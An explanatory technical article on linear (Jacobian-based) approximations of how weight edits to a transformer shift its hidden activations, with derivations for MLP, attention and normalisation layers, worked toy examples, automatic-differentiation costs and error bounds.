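# Linear approximations of how a model's hidden activations change when its weights are edited

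## What does it mean to approximate the effect of a weight edit linearly?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, but people often change them afterwards, for instance to fine-tune the model on new examples or to correct one wrong fact. A weight edit is any such change to a trained model, written Δθ, where θ stands for all the parameters together. It alters the network's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output. If the edit is small, we can estimate how the activations change by multiplying Δθ by the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. This estimate is linear in the edit, so doubling the edit doubles the predicted effect, and the predicted effects of two edits add.

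### Inside a transformer layer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds to the vector at every token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream.

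A layer makes two additions, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer ℓ computes

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attention moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes how much to take from each position it can draw on and adds the resulting mixture. The query and key weight matrices determine the proportions, and the value and output matrices determine the content. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention can carry information about the tower to the last position, where the model produces the next word.

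The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function σ, often ReLU, then acts on each entry separately. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix W₂ brings the result back to the size of the residual stream, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use a gated variant, which *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes as W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h). Here W_g and W_u each expand the vector, the model applies φ to the first result and multiplies it entry by entry with the second, and W_d brings the product back to the original size.

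These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that transformers apply to the vectors. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear map plus a constant, with one overall scaling factor. But a weight edit can change that factor, so a careful calculation of the edit's effect has to include it.

A hidden activation, written h_ℓ(x; θ), is the vector that a model with parameters θ computes at layer ℓ for input x at a given token position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares the resulting predictions with real text to compute a single number, the loss. Researchers often test linear approximations on logits or the loss, because logits determine the predictions users see and training minimizes the loss. These tests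 support only limited conclusions about hidden activations, because an activation can change substantially without changing the logits much, and errors in separate entries can cancel when combined into one number.

A linear formula for the change in h_ℓ shows what the change depends on, and people can solve it for the edit that would produce a change they want. Running the edited model gives the exact change, but only for one edit on one input, and it doesn't show which other edit would have worked better. When that is all someone needs, there is little reason to estimate the change, since the estimate takes roughly as much computing as the run, if not more.

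### From a derivative to a Jacobian

Take a toy neuron with one weight w and one input x, whose activation is h = (wx)². Set w = 3 and x = 1, so h = 9. The derivative of h with respect to w is 2wx², which is 6 here, so near w = 3 the activation rises about six times as fast as the weight. The first-order Taylor expansion turns this into a prediction:

h(w + Δw) ≈ h(w) + h′(w) Δw

For an edit of 0.1, the predicted change is 0.6 and the true change is 0.61. For an edit of 1, the predicted change is 6 and the true change is 7. Making the edit 10 times larger makes the error 100 times larger, from 0.01 to 1. For smooth functions, the error usually shrinks with the square of the edit, while the predicted change shrinks in proportion to the edit. So when the edit is small enough, the error is small compared with the predicted change.

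A real hidden activation has d entries and depends on D weights, which gives one derivative for every pair. The weight Jacobian J_ℓ(x) collects them in a matrix with d rows and D columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the activation changes as the j-th weight changes. The one-variable expansion then becomes

h_ℓ(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ h_ℓ(x; θ) + J_ℓ(x) Δθ

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, use this formula to relate weight changes to activation changes, and call J_ℓ(x) Δθ the pushforward of the edit. A plainer name is the first-order activation shift. The remainder is the true change in activations minus this shift, and the linear range is the set of edits for which the remainder is small compared with the shift.

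A model with 7 billion weights and activations of 4,096 entries has a weight Jacobian of about 29 trillion entries for each layer, input and token position. Nobody writes this matrix out, since software can compute the product J_ℓ(x) Δθ directly. The columns for weights in layers above ℓ are all zero, because those weights aren't used to compute h_ℓ.

Wherever the network is differentiable, the formula becomes accurate as the edit shrinks towards zero. (ReLU is not differentiable at zero.) How small the edit has to be in a particular model must be found by experiment.

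### The same edit shifts different inputs differently

The Jacobian's notation includes the input because the Jacobian depends on it. When the toy neuron's input is x = 2 instead of x = 1, the derivative is 24, and the same edit of 0.1 has a predicted effect of 2.4 instead of 0.6.

The simplest case in a transformer is an edit ΔW₂ to the output matrix of one MLP. Let m(x) be the expanded vector that W₂ multiplies. The activation at the end of that layer then changes by exactly ΔW₂ m(x), because W₂ is applied only once and nothing nonlinear follows it within the layer. The change still depends on the input through m(x). It doubles if m(x) doubles, and it is zero if m(x) is perpendicular to every row of ΔW₂.

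An edit to the matrix before the nonlinearity is more complicated. *WARP* (2026), which deals with repairing errors in transformer text models, has the approximation for this case:

σ((W + ΔW)v + b) ≈ σ(Wv + b) + J ΔW v

Here v is the vector entering the matrix, and J is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of σ for each neuron. The effect of the edit now depends on the input through both v and the slopes. With ReLU, every slope is either 0 or 1, so a small edit doesn't change the output of a neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero on one input, even if it changes that neuron's output a lot on another.

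An edit therefore has no single "effect on the activations", and a researcher who wants one vector has to average the shift over a set of inputs. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do this to obtain a candidate steering vector, a fixed vector that one adds to the activations at run time to change behaviour. However, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. Those Jacobians are derivatives of the final layer with respect to an earlier layer's activation, not with respect to the weights, but the same reasoning applies. If an edit shifts the activations one way on half the inputs and the opposite way on the other half, the average shift is close to zero and describes neither half.

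### Linear in what?

"Linear" appears in at least three different claims about neural networks, and researchers do not always make clear which one they mean.

For a fixed input, the central formula is linear in the weights θ. Replacing a whole network with this expansion around a fixed starting point gives a linearised model. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) starts from this replacement because, in certain cases, the weights provably move very little during training. The lectures treat the network's output, not its hidden activations. *Neural Networks Asymptotic Behaviours for the Resolution of Inverse Problems* (2024) notes that the linearised model is still a nonlinear function of its input. For example, the toy neuron linearised around w = 3 is 9x² + 6x²Δw, which is a straight line in Δw and a parabola in x.

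Linearity in the input, unlike linearity in the weights, describes how a network's output changes when the input varies and the weights stay fixed. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) compares networks with different weights by replacing every activation function with its tangent line. The resulting network is linear in its input but nonlinear in its weights, the reverse of a linearised model. It therefore keeps the interactions between weight changes in different layers, which a first-order expansion in the weights omits.

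*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much more exact kind of input linearity. For one fixed sequence of tokens, it differentiates the model while treating certain terms of the computation as constants. The resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduces the output vector of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of around one part in a million, which the ordinary Jacobian does not. This result applies to one input at a time and does not show what happens when someone edits the weights.

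The formula for a weight edit is easy to confuse with one for a change in the input. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) writes the change in a hidden state as Δh ≈ Jδ, which looks almost identical to the central formula, but its δ is random noise added to the input embedding and its J is a derivative with respect to the input. When a paper mentions "the Jacobian", it is worth checking what the derivative is taken with respect to.

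The linear representation hypothesis is even less closely related to linear approximations of weight edits. In its popular form, it holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to work from 2022. There might be a direction for "this text is in French", for example, and moving an activation along it would make the text more French. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week and months of the year, whose representations form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

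The accuracy of the central formula doesn't depend on any of this. The formula follows from differentiability and would hold for small edits even in a model that represented every concept as a circle. Conversely, a model could have a clean direction for French and still respond very nonlinearly to modest weight edits. Concept directions are relevant to interpreting a predicted shift, because J_ℓ(x) Δθ is only a list of numbers. Saying that an edit makes the model "more inclined to refuse" requires a known relation between activations and refusal, which in practice is often a direction.

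### Reading the formula forwards and backwards

The formula can be used to predict what an edit will do. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to random weight edits. Earlier work had improved language models on specific tasks by making many copies with random noise added to all the weights, keeping the copies that scored best on a small validation set, and having them vote. A first-order analysis led Dufour and colleagues to think that small perturbations act mainly by shifting the logits, in which case perturbing the logits directly should work about as well. On most reasoning tasks, it did. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding a fixed random bias to the logits of the unedited model raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for adding noise to all the weights with the same search budget.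 These results fit the first-order account but are weak evidence for it, because two methods can score equally well for different reasons and the comparison did not measure hidden activations.

Read backwards, the formula starts from a wanted change r in the activation and asks which edit produces it. One has to solve J_ℓ(x) Δθ = r for Δθ. There are far more unknowns than equations, so if a solution exists at all there are usually infinitely many. Suppose the edit is confined to one matrix that receives the vector v. The condition is then ΔW v = r. If r has 4,096 entries and v has 16,384, that makes 4,096 equations for about 67 million unknowns. The smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

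ΔW = r vᵀ / ‖v‖²

This matrix has rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same vector r. Multiplying it by v gives r, as required. Multiplying it by the vector u of another input gives r scaled by (v·u)/‖v‖², so the edit also changes the output for every input whose vector is not perpendicular to v. The choice among the many solutions therefore depends mostly on how the edit should affect other inputs.

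Fact editing, which changes a model's answer to one factual question, and unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data, mostly rely on the backward reading. *WARP* does too, although its target is an output rather than a hidden activation. It uses the approximation to assess how much the permitted weight updates can widen the gap between the correct class's score and those of competing classes.

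The backward reading relies more heavily on the approximation than the forward one does. In the forward reading the edit is given, so one can at least check whether it is small, whereas in the backward reading the equation determines its size. In the one-matrix example that size is ‖r‖/‖v‖, which grows with the size of the desired change, and nothing in the algebra keeps it inside the linear range. For an MLP's output matrix, a large edit causes no error at the edited layer, because the formula is exact there. Errors can start in the next layer, where the shifted activation passes through another round of normalisation, attention and σ.

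## How is the activation change computed, layer by layer?

The calculation follows the model's forward pass from the edited weights to the chosen hidden activation. At each step, it multiplies the shift from the previous step by a derivative, then adds any shift caused by edited weights in that step. The formula applies only while the original and edited models have the same input text. Once they generate different words, their inputs differ and it no longer applies.

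### One matrix and one nonlinearity

The simplest case is a layer h = φ(Wx), where x is the vector entering the matrix W and φ acts on each entry separately. Replacing W with W + ΔW turns Wx into Wx + ΔW x. Before the nonlinearity, the change is therefore exactly ΔW x, for an edit of any size, provided that x itself stays the same. The approximation enters only with φ, whose slopes at the old values multiply the entries of the change:

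Δh ≈ diag(φ′(Wx)) ΔW x

Here diag(φ′(Wx)) is the diagonal matrix of slopes, which *WARP* writes as *J*. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) start from this formula to analyse why fact edits damage a model's other abilities.

A two-neuron example is small enough to check by hand. Let φ be tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Let x = (1, 2), and let W₁ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.25. Both entries of W₁x are then 0.5, and both activations are tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462. The slope of tanh at 0.5 is about 0.786.

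Raising the top-right entry of W₁ by 0.05 raises the first pre-activation by 0.1, because that entry multiplies the 2 in x. The predicted change in h₁ is 0.0786 and the true change is 0.0749, so the prediction is about 5% too high. Raising the entry by 0.5 instead gives a predicted change of 0.786 and a true change of 0.443. The prediction would put h₁ at about 1.25, but tanh is always below 1. The error is larger because the formula still uses the slope at 0.5, while the pre-activation has moved from 0.5 to 1.5, where the slope is only 0.18.

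### The weight Jacobian in Kronecker form

The weight Jacobian multiplies a vector of weight changes, so to write it out one first has to turn the matrix ΔW into a vector. Stacking its columns on top of each other gives vec(ΔW), and then

ΔW x = (xᵀ ⊗ I) vec(ΔW)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the matrix on its left with that entry times the whole matrix on its right. I is the identity matrix with one row per output. For x = (1, 2), xᵀ ⊗ I has the rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2). The small edit becomes the vector (0, 0, 0.05, 0), and multiplying gives (0.1, 0), as before. With the slopes included, the Jacobian is

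J = diag(φ′(Wx)) (xᵀ ⊗ I)

and its rows in the example are (0.786, 0, 1.573, 0) and (0, 0.786, 0, 1.573).

Most entries in such a matrix are zeros or repeated values. For an MLP output matrix with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, xᵀ ⊗ I has about 275 billion entries, but the 16,384 entries of x determine all of them, so it is enough to store x.

The Kronecker form also makes it easy to find edits that don't change the layer's output for a given input. For example, raising the top-right entry of W₁ by 0.05 and lowering the top-left entry by 0.1 leaves W₁x unchanged when x = (1, 2), but not when x = (1, 1). *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on editing language models, puts the inputs from many examples side by side in a matrix of this kind. Edits that this matrix sends to zero leave the layer's output unchanged on all of those examples. The paper puts I first in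 the product, which is the order that results from stacking the rows of ΔW instead of its columns.

### The gated MLP

In the gated MLP, an edit can change three weight matrices. Let x now be the normalised vector that enters it, and write

a_g = W_g x,  a_u = W_u x,  m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u

The output is W_d m. Applying the product rule to m and then to W_d m gives the expansion that Adila and colleagues derive for weight edits:

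ΔMLP(x) ≈ ΔW_d m + W_d [φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g x)] + W_d [φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u x)]

The down term, ΔW_d m, applies the edited part of W_d to the old expanded vector. The gate term follows an edit to W_g through the slope of φ, scaled by a_u. The up term follows an edit to W_u, scaled by how far the gate φ(a_g) is open. (Adila and colleagues set this expansion beside the one for a change in x, in order to compare fine-tuning with steering.)

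An edit's effect depends on the state of each neuron's gate. In many current models φ is SiLU, which multiplies its input by a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. At a_g = 0, SiLU is zero but its slope is 0.5, so a small edit to W_u has no effect through that neuron, while a small edit to W_g has an effect proportional to a_u. At a_g = −10, both SiLU and its slope are close to zero, so neither edit has much effect.

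Within the layer, the linear approximation is exact for an edit to W_d alone, as it is for W₂ in the classic MLP. It is also exact for an edit to W_u alone, because nothing nonlinear acts on a_u. It is not exact for an edit to W_g, whose effect passes through the nonlinearity φ. Editing two matrices together adds a further error, because the approximation omits the products of the two edits.

### Attention and other token positions

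A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so one edit to an MLP produces a shift at each position that depends on the vector at that position. These shifts spread to other positions only through attention, because the MLP processes each position separately.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. Let x_i be the normalised vector at position i. At the current position t, a head computes the query q = W_Q x_t. For every position i up to t, it computes a key k_i = W_K x_i, a value v_i = W_V x_i and a score z_i = q·k_i/√d_h, where d_h is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into proportions p_i that add up to 1. The head then forms the mixture a = Σ p_i v_i and adds W_O a to the residual stream.

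With δ for a first-order change, the mixture shifts by

δa = Σ_i p_i δv_i + Σ_i p_i δz_i (v_i − a)

The terms with δv_i are changes in content. The terms with δz_i are changes in the proportions. Raising the score of one position pulls the mixture towards that position's value, and raising all the scores by the same amount does nothing. The changes themselves are

δv_i = ΔW_V x_i + W_V δx_i

δz_i = (δq·k_i + q·δk_i)/√d_h

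and δq and δk_i have the same form as δv_i. The ΔW part comes from an edit in this layer, and the part with δx comes from a shift that arrives from below. Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, derive the equivalent rules in matrix form for a whole sequence at once.

As in the MLP, the linear approximation is exact at the edited layer for some of these edits. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) deletes the direction of a unit vector u by replacing W_O with W_O(I − uuᵀ). This removes exactly (W_O u)(u·a) from what the head adds to the residual stream, even if the edit is large. The approximation is also exact when only W_V is edited, but generally not when W_Q or W_K is edited, because the effects of those edits pass through the softmax, which is nonlinear.

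Now suppose that the weights in this layer stay fixed and a shift arrives at one earlier position j. Khemais gives its effect on the mixture at t as a single derivative:

∂a/∂x_j = p_j W_V + p_j (v_j − a)(W_Kᵀ q)ᵀ/√d_h

The part with W_V accounts for the changed content of position j, and the rest for the changed attention to it. Both parts contain the factor p_j, so to first order, a position that receives almost no attention contributes almost nothing to the change. This approximation can be badly wrong if the shift is large. If p_j is 0.001 and the shift raises the score by 5, the linear formula gives a new proportion of 0.006, while the true value is about 0.13.

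Khemais used the formula to derive an upper limit on the size of this derivative, then compared that limit with finite-difference estimates at 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. No estimate exceeded the limit, but the limit was 12 to 111 times larger than the estimates, so this is a weak check on the formula. The main support for the formula is still the algebra used to derive it.

In language models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a shift in one position's activation can spread only to later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", an edit to an early MLP shifts the activation at "Tower", and attention in later layers can carry that shift to "of". The edit also acts directly at "of", where the MLP receives a different input vector. An edit to the last layer's MLP has only the direct effect, because no attention follows it.

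### Through the layers above

Above the edited layer the weights are unchanged, so the edit affects the rest of the model only by changing the activations that go into it. Each layer computes h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1}(h_ℓ), where F_{ℓ+1} stands for everything the layer adds. Its derivative is I + F′_{ℓ+1}. The shift thus continues up the residual stream unchanged, and the layer adds its own response to it. Multiplying the derivatives of all the layers in between gives the layer-to-layer Jacobian:

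J_ℓ→L = (I + F′_L) ⋯ (I + F′_{ℓ+1})

Attention carries shifts between tokens, so this matrix has to cover all token positions together. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 activation entries each, it would have about 17 trillion entries, roughly half of them zero because a shift at one token can't affect earlier tokens.

Normalisation is the first operation in each module. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector r by its root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned scale γ, entry by entry. Khemais writes its derivative as

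ρ diag(γ)(I − (ρ²/d) r rᵀ)

where d is the number of entries and ρ is one over the root mean square, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor ρ means that a shift of a given length has less effect on the module when the residual stream is large. The bracket removes almost all of the shift that points along r, so a shift that only lengthens the activation has almost no effect on the module's output. Editing γ itself causes a shift of Δγ times the normalised vector.

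The normalised shift then enters attention, through the rules above, or the MLP. For a gated MLP, Adila and colleagues give the matrix that multiplies it:

W_d [diag(φ(a_g)) W_u + diag(a_u ⊙ φ′(a_g)) W_g]

These layers change the direction of a shift considerably. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, edited 2,000 facts in Llama3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a method that spreads its edits over the MLPs of layers 4 to 8. They compared the change each edit made at its own layer with the change it caused at layer 8. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.72 for edits at layer 7, 0.54 at layer 6, 0.41 at layer 5 and 0.34 at layer 4. These results show that J_ℓ→L matters, but not how accurate it is, because they compare two measured shifts in hidden activations rather than a predicted shift with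 a true one.

When several layers contain edits, their first-order shifts add up. Let s_ℓ be the shift that the edits in layer ℓ cause at the end of that layer, with the unedited model's activations as input. If the layer has edits in both attention and the MLP, s_ℓ includes the MLP's response to the attention shift. The total shift δ_ℓ then follows from the one below:

δ_ℓ = s_ℓ + J_{ℓ−1→ℓ} δ_{ℓ−1}

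Repeating this up to layer L gives δ_L = Σ_ℓ J_ℓ→L s_ℓ. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of sum for low-rank adapters, the small weight edits learned in LoRA fine-tuning. By the chain rule, each edited matrix contributes its own term.

The sum leaves out the product of the output edit and the true change in h₁. To extend the tanh example, suppose y = h₁ + h₂, so both output weights are 1, and we raise the weight on h₁ by 0.1 while making the small edit to W₁. The predicted change in y is 0.0786 from the edit to W₁ plus 0.1 × 0.462 from the edit to the output weight, or 0.1249 in total. The true change is 0.1286. The omitted product is 0.0075, but the prediction also overestimates the change in h₁ by 0.0037, which cancels part of that error. The predicted change is therefore 3% too low for the output, compared with 5% too high for h₁.

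For edits in two layers, Khemais isolates the missing interaction by running four versions of the model: unedited, with each edit alone, and with both. The interaction is the effect of both edits together minus the sum of their separate effects. It arises because the earlier edit changes the activations that the later edited layer receives. Khemais removed pairs of components from different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a measurable interaction on three of five test sentences. However, Khemais measured the model's choice between two answers rather than its hidden activations. Removing a whole component is also a much larger edit than the formula is meant for.

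### Computing the shift without storing the Jacobian

Software can apply all these rules in a single forward pass by carrying two vectors at every step, the ordinary activation and its shift. This is forward-mode automatic differentiation, and its result, J_ℓ Δθ, is a Jacobian-vector product. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls the method "matrix-free" because it never builds the Jacobian. Building the whole Jacobian this way would take one pass per weight, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as computationally demanding when there are many inputs.

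Studying a few chosen edits doesn't require all those columns. Kunda and colleagues fine-tuned models separately for three writing styles and gave each resulting weight edit an adjustable strength. They differentiated the hidden activations with respect to these strengths, so their Jacobian has three columns. For each prompt, each column is a single Jacobian-vector product.

Most users can let a software library apply the rules. Liu, Golatkar and Soatto wrote them out by hand for vision transformers and fine-tuned the linearised models. They report that training and inference take the same order of magnitude of computation as for the ordinary network. Their results are classification accuracies, which don't measure how well the linearised model reproduces the original's hidden activations. Anyone copying their rules will need to correct the one for the GELU activation function. Its slope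 is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density, but the paper prints Φ in both places.

According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a Jacobian-vector product takes roughly twice the computation and memory of the function itself. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives an upper bound of 2.5 function evaluations per input, and a single edit direction counts as one input. This bound uses a standard measure of work that includes moving data as well as arithmetic. The ratio can be higher if only multiplications are counted. If an edit changes every matrix, each matrix step needs Wx, ΔW x and W δx, while the ordinary pass needs only Wx. For a low-rank edit, ΔW x takes little computation, and layers below the lowest edited one need no extra work.

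Running the original model and the edited model once each gives the exact change and takes about as much compute as one forward-mode pass. But that single forward-mode pass gives the predicted change for every multiple of the edit.

Reverse mode starts from a direction v in activation space and computes vᵀJ_ℓ, which has one entry per weight. This is backpropagation, the method used in training, applied to the number v·h_ℓ instead of the loss. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that one forward and one backward pass are enough, but that reverse mode takes more resources than forward mode because it has to store intermediate results. *On Neural Differential Equations* gives a corresponding upper bound of four evaluations per output, so four for a single direction v. Recovering a full shift of 4,096 entries would take 4,096 backward passes.

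Reverse mode saves computation when there are many candidate edits. In the tanh example, v = (1, 0) selects h₁ and gives the vector (0.786, 0, 1.573, 0), whose dot product with any edit to W₁ is the predicted change in h₁. Someone with a known direction for refusal and a thousand candidate edits would need one reverse pass and a thousand dot products per input, while forward mode would need a thousand passes per input.

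Reverse mode's result is usually called a vector-Jacobian product and forward mode's a Jacobian-vector product, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) swaps the two terms. The results can be told apart by their shape, since reverse mode's has one entry per weight and forward mode's has one per activation.

Finite differences need no differentiation software. One scales the edit down by a small factor ε, runs the model with εΔθ, subtracts the original activations and divides by ε. This takes one forward pass beyond the original run, the same as running the fully edited model. In the tanh example with ε = 0.1, it gives 0.0783 instead of 0.0786. Using one more forward pass to run the model with −εΔθ, and dividing the difference between the two perturbed runs by 2ε, gives 0.0786.

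Choosing ε is difficult because curvature distorts the estimate when ε is too large and rounding distorts it when ε is too small. People often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits, so changing a weight by less than about 0.2% can leave the stored number unchanged. Forward mode avoids this problem because it keeps Δθ separate from θ. The remainder for a given edit and input is the true change, found by also running the edited model, minus the forward-mode shift.

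## How small must an edit be for the approximation to hold?

How large an edit can be before the linear approximation fails depends on the edit's direction, the input and the layer being measured. Two direct tests on logits give a rough idea of the scale. Linear predictions were still useful for random noise of about 0.001 per weight in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for an edit along the gradient with a total length of about 0.01 in a 4-billion-parameter model. They failed at six to ten times those sizes. There seems to be no comparable published measurement of how weight edits change a language model's hidden activations, so any estimate for them has to rely on theory and indirect evidence.

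### Where the remainder comes from

One source of error is the curvature of a smooth nonlinearity. If an edit changes a neuron's pre-activation a by Δa, the linear formula omits the second-order Taylor term, ½φ″(a)(Δa)². In the earlier tanh example, φ″(0.5) is about −0.727. For Δa = 0.1, the omitted term is about −0.0036, which accounts for nearly all of the error of −0.0037.

ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, so the linear approximation is exact for a neuron whose pre-activation stays on one side of zero. But if the pre-activation falls from 0.04 to −0.06, the predicted change in activation is −0.1 and the true change is −0.04. The closer a pre-activation is to zero, the smaller the edit that can cause an error. Over a whole layer, the total error grows more smoothly with the size of the edit. Doubling the edit makes about twice as many neurons cross zero and roughly doubles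 the typical error in each neuron that crosses, so the total error grows about fourfold.

The formula omits products of edits to different matrices, and these can add up over many layers. In a chain of 32 layers that each multiply their input by 1, raising every multiplier by 1% increases the output by 37.5%, but the formula gives 32%. If only one multiplier changed, the formula would be exact. In a transformer, the residual stream carries much of the signal past each layer, which weakens this effect. Products also arise within a layer. For example, the formula omits the term δq·δk/√d_h that editing both W_Q and W_K adds to an attention score.

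The softmax in attention adds its own error, because its proportions must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose two positions have equal scores, so each gets a proportion of 0.5. Raising one score by 1 gives a predicted proportion of 0.75 and a true one of 0.73. Raising it by 4 gives a predicted proportion of 1.5, which is impossible, and a true one of 0.98. In the earlier example of a position with almost no attention, the predicted proportion was too low instead of too high.

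Normalisation also makes the response nonlinear. Suppose a shift is perpendicular to the residual stream vector and a tenth as long. Adding it makes the vector slightly longer, and normalisation scales the vector back down. The linear formula misses this rescaling, which produces an error of about 5% of the predicted shift. If the shift is as long as the vector, the error is 41%. The error therefore depends on the shift's length relative to the residual stream vector at that position. Because the neglected terms grow with the square of the shift, Adila and colleagues recommend small interventions, or a penalty during training that keeps them small.

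### What later layers do to the error

Each later layer passes on the error that reaches it and adds a new one. In the worst case this grows very fast. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit for a plain ReLU network without a residual stream. An edit ΔW_ℓ in layer ℓ changes the output by at most

‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖ ‖ΔW_ℓ‖ ‖h_{ℓ−1}‖

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With 20 later matrices of norm 2, the product of their norms is about a million. Strictly, this limits the whole change and not the remainder. An edit would only reach the limit if its effect lay along the most stretched direction of every matrix in turn.

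Real layers usually respond almost linearly to small shifts in their input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares a transformer layer's true response to such a shift with the response that its Jacobian predicts. Each shift was an activation vector multiplied by a value from −0.5 to 0.5. For values smaller than 0.1, the error was consistently around 5% across 46 randomly selected Jacobians. This directly tests one factor in the layer-to-layer Jacobian, but errors of this size could add up or partly cancel over 20 layers.

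*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies larger shifts, which come from corrupted input text. It moves the activations of four pretrained models step by step from their values on clean text to their values on corrupted text, and compares linear predictions of the changes in the logits with the true changes. A quarter of the way along, the two match closely. At the full distance, the errors are about eight times larger for examples where the model fails to recover from the corruption than for those where it recovers. The errors also grow with depth in all four models. These experiments changed no weights, but the layers above respond to a given shift in the same way whatever caused it.

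The effect of a change in activations doesn't always grow smoothly with the size of the change. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), rotating the activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards directions for wealth or gender has little effect on later layers until the angle passes a threshold. A Jacobian computed at the starting point captures only the small effect below the threshold, so the first-order formula would greatly underestimate the effect of a weight edit that shifts activations past such a threshold.

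### What the Taylor bound guarantees

The Jacobian changes along the way from the old weights to the new ones, while the linear formula uses its starting value throughout. Subtracting the prediction from the true change gives an exact expression for the remainder:

R(Δθ) = ∫₀¹ [J_ℓ(θ + tΔθ) − J_ℓ(θ)] Δθ dt

If the Jacobian changes by at most K per unit of distance in weight space, the bracket is at most K t‖Δθ‖ in size. Integrating over t gives

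‖R(Δθ)‖ ≤ (K/2) ‖Δθ‖²

*Refresh or Realize?* (2026) proves this for any function whose Jacobian changes at a limited rate. The result covers smooth activation functions such as SiLU, but not ReLU, whose slope jumps. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (2025) derives a similar bound for the output of a deep network. This bound includes a factor that grows with the square of the input's length, so the same edit can be within the guaranteed range for one input and outside it for another.

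Kunda and colleagues state a bound for hidden activations in terms of the adjustable strengths of their fine-tuned edits. If s is the list of strengths, the remainder satisfies

‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ Σ_i sup ‖H_s h_{ℓ,i}‖_F ‖s‖²

Here H_s h_{ℓ,i} is the matrix of second derivatives of the activation's i-th entry with respect to the strengths. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and "sup" means the largest value between no edit and the full edit. For the toy neuron h = (wx)² with x = 1, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the bound for an edit of 1 is 1, which equals the true error.

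In a large network, the bound can be much larger than the typical error. It uses the greatest curvature anywhere along the path, even if most of the path is nearly straight. It also adds up the worst errors of all the entries, which usually gives a much larger number than the length of the error vector. If 4,096 entries all have errors of the same size, this step alone makes the bound 64 times too large. The Frobenius norm also counts curvature in every direction, although an edit has only one. This makes little difference with three strengths but could make an enormous difference with billions of separate weights. We can therefore conclude very little from a large bound, although a small one would guarantee that the formula works.

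A small remainder also does not guarantee a small relative error. The relative error is the remainder divided by ‖J_ℓ Δθ‖, the size of the predicted change, which is very small for some edits. The toy neuron at w = 0 has a derivative of zero, so the predicted change is zero for every edit and the remainder is the entire change. The same is true of edits chosen to have no first-order effect on certain inputs. On those inputs, the useful measure is the absolute size of the remainder.

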